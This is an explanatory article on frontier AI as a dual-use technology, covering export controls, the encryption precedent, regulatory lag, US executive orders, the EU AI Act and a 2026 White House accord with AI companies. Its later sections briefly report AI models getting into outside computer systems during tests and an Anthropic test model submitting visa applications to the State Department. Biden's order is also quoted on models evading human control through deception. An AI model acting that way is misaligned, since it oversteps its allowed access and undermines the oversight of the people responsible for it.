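# Frontier AI as a dual-use technology: economic growth, industrial change, security and the pace of development

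## What makes frontier AI a dual-use technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Governments call it a dual-use technology because the same ability can serve civilian and military purposes, or helpful and harmful ones. For example, a model that can find flaws in a program helps an intruder break in as much as it helps an engineer repair the program, because finding the flaw takes the same work in both cases.

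In June 2026 this overlap took a commercial product off the market for more than two weeks. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders relied on this ability every day. It had an obvious interest in making the request look ordinary. Still, nobody can tell from the wording of such a request whether the person typing it owns the code or plans to attack it. Commerce lifted the restrictions on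 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

### Two meanings of the term

In export-control law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses this definition, which comes from the main international agreement on such goods.

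Biologists use the term "dual-use" more broadly, for research that is done for a good purpose but that somebody could easily misapply to do harm. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but an attacker could use the same results to choose which mutations to make. No army was involved, and part of the danger was that an accident could happen in the laboratory.

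The choice of definition changes what a government looks for. An export official asks where an item is going and who will use it, and mostly ignores domestic sales. A biosafety board asks what anybody could do with the work, at home or abroad, on purpose or by mistake. Frontier AI raises both sets of questions. An export licence is aimed at problems such as a foreign army that might use a model to plan operations, but it does nothing about a domestic criminal who uses the model to write malware. Governments also differ in how they use the term "dual-use". CFG noted in 2024 that the US government applied it to general-purpose AI models, while the EU's AI Act does not use it and does not explicitly address weapons development.

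### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The export-control meaning of "dual-use" grew out of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty behind it, but its members agreed on three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military value. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the East. In the best-known breach, in the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Shipyards everywhere used such machines to cut propellers, and US officials concluded that these had helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

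CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The new body was looser and named no enemy. Russia joined at the start, but China has never belonged. Its 42 participating states agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list, which sets technical thresholds for items such as lasers, sensors and avionics. Each state decides which exports to license, and no member can veto another's sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using the Commerce Control List.

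Wassenaar's lists cover software as well as goods, but they leave out most software that is "generally available to the public", because a licence cannot restrict access to something that anyone can already buy or download. A widely used AI model fits this exemption fairly well, whatever its abilities. When CFG reviewed the multilateral lists, none named advanced AI models, although several covered software made for developing weapons.

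### The cryptography precedent

Governments had already tried to control the export of one powerful kind of general software, encryption. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside weapons. Companies could readily export mass-market programs only if the secret key was short, typically 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. Software makers therefore sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit session of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary workstations.

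Export controls failed to contain encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and users soon carried it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict books. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued the government and persuaded a federal court that source code was speech under the First Amendment. Businesses also opposed the controls, because American firms were losing customers to foreign sellers of strong encryption and online shopping could not grow without strong encryption.

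The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. He argued in the order that the state may control encryption software for what it does when it runs, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. The same argument has returned with AI. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export retail encryption of any key length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries, and let programmers post source code publicly if they notified the government. In 2015 researchers showed that the old policy had left many websites and browsers vulnerable, because attackers could still force them to fall back on the weak "export-grade" ciphers of the 1990s.

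An even closer parallel to the software flaw example came in 2013, when the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their list, aiming at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered the tools and reports they exchanged to repair flaws. In 2017 the states exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. The exemption depends on the purpose of an exchange, because defenders and attackers can use the same technical information.

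The precedent applies partly to AI. A finished model is a file, and if it leaks, it will spread as the encryption program PGP did. But unlike writing and running an encryption program, training a frontier model can't be done on an ordinary computer.

### How AI entered the law

The US government first wrote the term into AI policy in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with all of these properties:

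- it learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it predicts parts of the data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it works across a wide range of contexts;
- it shows, or could show after easy modification, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health.

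The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The weapons example fits the export-control meaning of dual-use. The last example fits neither meaning well, because no one is using a model that escapes its operators' control. Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the order's definition, because a user might remove them.

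A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Until Commerce settled on better criteria, companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The Federal Register text also singles out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full theoretical speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. A company could work out the number of operations before training began. But as training methods improve, developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models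 that it would once have caught.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent reporting rule. Biden's officials had already used the order's figure of 10^26 operations in export controls, and California adopted the same figure in its frontier AI law later that year.

A week before Biden left office, Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on AI chips that also controlled the export of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a working model. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the control covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the parameters private. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded every model whose weights were widely available,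 and every closed model weaker than the best open one, even if trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export to most destinations without a licence. BIS had accepted the lesson of cryptography, that licensing what anyone can download achieves nothing. As a result, the threshold for control would have risen each time someone published a stronger open model, so open developers anywhere could have gradually narrowed the rule's reach.

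Nobody had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. Commerce had only begun the rescission, and a year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditing office. Many accounts wrongly treat the rule as repealed. The GAO also held that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

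Commerce had no working category for model weights, so when it wanted to restrict Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. Commerce could also reach foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Lawfare explains that under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

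*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it is a considerable stretch to say a user who types a question into a model has received technology. The user sees an answer but never the weights, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce would probably reply that enough answers could amount to a transfer through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. The essay counters with an older exclusion in the same regulations, under which giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay has the stronger argument under the existing text, but that text was written before anyone could copy a model's abilities by asking it questions.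 When Commerce partly eased the order in late June, Tech Policy Press noted that it had done little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls in this way.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Export lists depend on officials being able to describe an item and its military use. This is harder with AI because it looks like a general-purpose technology, a term economists apply to inventions such as the steam engine and electricity. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual three criteria in 1995: the technology spreads across most industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it.

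AI meets the criterion of spread, at least in the range of industries that use it. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) describes AI as present in virtually all industries, and *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists uses from logistics and finance to medical diagnosis and public administration. Neither paper shows how heavily firms in those industries rely on it.

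Improvement in the models is easier to show. In 2024, CFG found little evidence that existing models significantly worsened dual-use risks. Two years later, the US and British governments were helping Anthropic test one model's safeguards against misuse, an effort that took thousands of hours in total.

The criterion of further invention is the least settled. Zeytoon-Nejad compares AI to electricity, whose largest benefits came from productivity gains in other industries rather than from the power companies. Most of those gains took decades because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around electric motors. AI has begun to prompt further inventions in software and science, but most industries are at an early stage of reorganizing around it.

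Zeytoon-Nejad also describes how a developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model but very little to serve each additional user. The low cost per user lets a small clinic or a school use the same model as a bank, but it also gives access to criminals who could never have paid to develop it.

### AI beside nuclear material, pathogens and cryptography

Policy-makers often use older dual-use technologies, especially nuclear material, as models for AI. The table compares them on five factors that determine how well a control can work.

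| | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States and the operators they license | Universities, health agencies, drug companies | Government agencies at first, then academics and firms | A small number of companies, mainly for civilian customers |
| How easily it copies | It does not copy | It multiplies in a laboratory | Perfectly and at no cost | A finished model copies like any file; training a new one is very expensive |
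| Physical input | Uranium, with centrifuges or reactors | A sample or synthetic DNA, common equipment, skill | An ordinary computer | Thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity |
| Visibility of use | High: large plants, and inspectors who measure the material | Low: small laboratories, and a treaty without inspections | Very low | Good for the company that hosts a model; almost none once others hold the weights |
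| Separating harmful from useful | Fairly clear: most reactor fuel is under 5% uranium-235, weapons material about 90% | Difficult: vaccine and weapons research share methods | Almost impossible: one cipher protects a bank and a spy | Difficult: repairing and attacking software begin with the same search |

The comparison with nuclear technology fails first on who controls the technology. Governments built nuclear weapons before anyone built a nuclear power station, and they kept control of the nuclear material. With AI the order is reversed. Bowne stresses that commercial firms fund and develop most AI for civilian purposes, so the US Defense Department, as a customer, has to persuade them to work with it. A government that restricts frontier AI is therefore restricting products that its own economy, and often its own army, buys from private companies.

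AI becomes easier to copy and needs less hardware once a model has been trained. Training requires large data centres, which outsiders have some hope of noticing and which, like enrichment plants, only a few actors can afford. It produces a file of weights. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable partly for that reason. If the company publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, it loses that control, as the American government did with PGP once the software had gone abroad. The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because running a large model still takes substantial hardware, though far less than training one.

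Biology is the closest match to AI in how hard it is to separate good uses from bad, and it also offers a modest remedy. In the 2023 order, Biden directed officials to promote screening by companies that make synthetic DNA, which would check both their customers and the sequences ordered. This screening doesn't restrict knowledge, but it adds a check at the step where a plan has to become physical. A biological attack designed with AI would have to pass through that step, while a cyberattack has no equivalent step.

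### Whether the label is too broad to guide policy

Almost everything has a military or harmful use. Electricity runs weapons factories, and German makers of clockwork toys switched to making shell fuzes in the world wars. If AI is dual-use in the way electricity is, the label doesn't help officials decide what to license, and it may do harm by letting people justify restrictions on ordinary software in the language of weapons control. Dual-use lists have worked because they are narrow, specifying lasers of a certain power or machine tools of a certain precision. CFG doubts that the bodies behind these lists could write equally specific entries for general-purpose models, whose full range of abilities even specialists struggle to test.

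Defenders of the label answer that governments can single out specific capabilities instead of controlling AI as a whole. The US government did this in an executive order of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares to Wassenaar's treatment of sensors and lasers. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", which its developer may submit for government review up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. This test is better targeted than a count of training operations because it measures the ability that officials fear. But the review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. A capability test also doesn't solve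 the problem of the software flaw, because the models it identifies as very good at finding flaws are the ones that cyber defenders most want.

The other option is to control the chips. R Street, a free-market think tank that criticised the order against Anthropic, argues that export controls can only work where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors can track goods by serial number but cannot track software. Chips have serial numbers, but they are also dual-use, so the objection about breadth applies to them too, though to a lesser degree. CFG points to American universities that have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research and threaten nobody. The risk comes from a very large number of chips in one place and depends on what their owner does with them, but a border licence does not record either of these things. CFG would prefer chips that can prove their location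 and that an authority could switch off remotely. When it wrote in 2024, no chip had these features, and it expected ordinary export controls to remain the only practical, if inferior, tool for some time.

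## How governments came to treat the speed of AI as a problem

Most of the controls described so far fell behind the technology, from the fixed compute threshold to the export rules that Commerce had to stretch to cover Fable. Policy researchers use the term "regulatory lag" for the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast governments can make rules for it. Since 2023, some governments have treated the speed of AI as a danger and tried to catch up with it, while others have treated it as a national asset that too many rules could waste. The US government has held both views, sometimes in the same document.

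### Regulatory lag and the Collingridge dilemma

Laws lag behind AI because lawmakers have to notice a problem, agree on a text and give companies time to comply, while the companies keep developing the technology. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add a chapter for the kind of model behind it. The Act became law in 2024.

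Legal scholars also call this "the pacing problem". The phrase is confusing here because "pacing" in AI policy now means a remedy, which is to deliberately limit how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without stopping development.

Faster lawmaking would fix the lag between technology and law only if lawmakers knew what to write. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, explained why they often don't in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the harms are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control, and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma.

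One of his examples was the motor car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen the smog, or the suburbs that people could reach only by car.

Collingridge also asked why technologies become hard to change. One cause, which he called entrenchment, is that other things adjust to the technology. With leaded petrol, for example, manufacturers designed engines that needed it and oil companies built refineries to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing the engines and refineries together. Another cause is competition, because a firm or an army that stops to reconsider may lose to a rival that doesn't. He advised decision makers to rely less on forecasts, admit their ignorance, and prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo.

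People who want to wait before regulating AI can argue that nobody yet knows which harms to regulate, while those who want restraint can reply that by the time anyone knows, hospitals, banks and armies will depend on the systems. Slowing development keeps AI easier to change for longer, but it does less to show what the harms will be, because many effects of a technology become visible only when a lot of people use it. Testing can reveal some of them earlier, and governments have put much of their effort into it.

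### The pause letter, Bletchley and the Biden order

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company.

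No major laboratory paused, and no government ordered a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. His criticism was fair, because there was no agreed way to measure whether an unfinished model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". Still, the letter changed the debate. Earlier proposals had mostly dealt with particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition or hiring, but the signatories treated the rate of progress itself as the danger.

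In the same week, the British government published a white paper that promised "pro-innovation" regulation without a new law. In November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They treated the fast and uncertain rate of change as a danger and a reason to study the risks urgently, but none of them promised to slow development.

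Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had explained this approach a week earlier, when he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and Sunak responded by creating an AI Safety Institute to test models and build that understanding. The United States set up a counterpart. At the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with the leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

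President Biden signed his order on AI two days before the summit opened. He presented speed as both a danger and an asset, arguing that the pace of progress compelled the United States to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society". The reporting duties described earlier followed from the same idea, and companies subject to them could continue developing AI without permission.

A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the nearest thing to a promise about the pace of development. Sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its models had crossed them.

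### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU imposed wider duties than Biden had on developers of the largest models. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

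The EU AI Act makes some allowance for AI advancing faster than the law. The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. The larger changes to the timetable concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs critical infrastructure. Their duties were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow, and partly because it was worried about Europe's competitiveness. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to December 2027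 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

### Speed as a national asset

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The new order treated speed as an asset and regulation that might slow development as the danger.

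His vice-president, JD Vance, took this message to the next AI summit, in Paris that February, where he told the other governments that nobody would win the AI future through "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its main work was still testing frontier models. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

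Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. Most of its more than 90 recommended actions are meant to speed up AI development, through fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. The plan also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It therefore acknowledges that fast progress brings dangers, but proposes to watch for them without slowing development.

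The American position abroad stayed much the same into 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contrasted the heavy focus on safety at Bletchley with the New Delhi declaration, which stresses voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation.

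### State laws, and the order against them

With no federal law in place, two large states wrote their own. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals mainly with disclosure.

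The California law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. State officials must review its definitions every year and recommend updates, another attempt to keep the rules from falling behind the technology.

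New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law closely. Once the New York law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires companies to wait before training or releasing a model.

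President Trump argued that fifty different sets of state AI rules would slow American companies in a race with foreign rivals. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules, so Trump used an executive order instead. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. About a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law.

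A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration also asked Congress to override state laws in a legislative framework that would create no new regulatory body. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

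### The order of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. The Trump administration then began drafting an order on the cyber risks of frontier models. Politico published a draft on 22 May, and Trump was due to sign the order late that month. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site, he postponed the signing after objections from industry, including those from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Lawyers at Pillsbury also understood that officials had edited the order to address industry's concerns.

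The main objection was to the length of a government review. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. It also adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

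Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order opens by praising American innovation and refusing to "stifle" it with burdensome regulation, then admits that advanced AI also creates "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service describes the order as framing AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Trump also treats speed as part of the remedy, promising to deploy the best technology "rapidly" against threats.

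The part about frontier models is short. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
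3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still building would qualify.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

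News reports differ on what the 30 days precede. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), for example, describes 30 days of "pre-release" access for the government and certain infrastructure operators, which many readers would take to mean 30 days before the public gets the model. Under the order, the government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, who may well include infrastructure operators. The public gets the model later, if at all, and the order doesn't fix how long the partners have it before then. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government a single day would still be within the framework.

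The order covers less than its title suggests. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Trump also did not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during its 30 days.

Trump specified that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. PPC Land nevertheless presented the order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, on the ground that in both cases the government wants to see powerful models before the public does. The two orders share that aim, but Biden's required companies to send in reports, while Trump's invites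 them to hand over the model itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called Trump's order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. It was the administration's first presidential order on the subject, but CAISI had already inherited agreements from 2024 under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access to new models.

Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. CISA must issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and a clearinghouse will coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this work together with the aim of keeping the United States the global leader in AI innovation.

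The ban on licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Later the same month, Commerce used its export powers against Fable and Mythos. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government restored some US companies' access to Mythos on 26 June, before it lifted the restrictions. For those two weeks Anthropic needed the government's agreement to supply its own product, which is close to the licensing the order had ruled out. Since then, other developers have had a strong reason to volunteer for review.

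The agencies agreed the voluntary framework with the leading companies at a White House meeting in early August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter posted by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They pointed out that the process gives the government priority access to frontier systems and argued that such a framework must be public.

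### The White House Accord

By September the pressure to do more was coming from inside the industry. Hundreds of AI company employees had signed a letter in July asking Washington to help prepare ways of pacing development, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside computer systems. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.)

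Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to his company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

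- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
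- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have used a similar arrangement for decades. One group manages the risk, a second checks the first, and auditors who report to the board check both. The weakness in this case is that each company writes its own controls, so an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures even if they are poor.

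Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its signatories accept that it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation.

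The four layers don't limit the pace of development either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down among the signatories, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The one-page text is vague enough to support both readings.

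### The search for something binding

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. In its first action, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force told companies to report and correct any rogue behaviour at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this "a rare effort" by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

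The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but they did not turn this demand into a rule. At the first official meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on control of the models. According to the White House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

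In December the six companies set deadlines for their pledges. By 31 December each will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

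Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The export restrictions on Fable and Mythos, which lasted less than three weeks, are therefore the clearest case since the June order in which the federal government has legally restricted a frontier model.

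Stronger bills had appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, despite the wording of the June order. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

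The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It is also the first of these bills to deal with pace directly. CAISI could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources it puts into development, and require a set level of human oversight. Together these powers would let officials ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the work of building their successors. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, so it would still suffer from regulatory lag. Hashim and colleagues, who support the bill, regard this delay as its biggest problem.

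### Which instruments inform, test, delay or forbid

Governments and companies use these instruments to inform officials or the public about a model, test it, delay its release or forbid it. Some instruments serve more than one of these purposes.

| Instrument | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Delay: six months without training stronger models | None; a request |
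| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Inform: shared study of risks | None |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Inform: reports on training and on safety tests | Binding until January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Forbid, if a company finds that it has crossed its own threshold | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Inform and test; the Commission can also forbid | Binding |
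| California and New York laws | Inform: published frameworks and incident reports | Binding; New York's from January 2027 |
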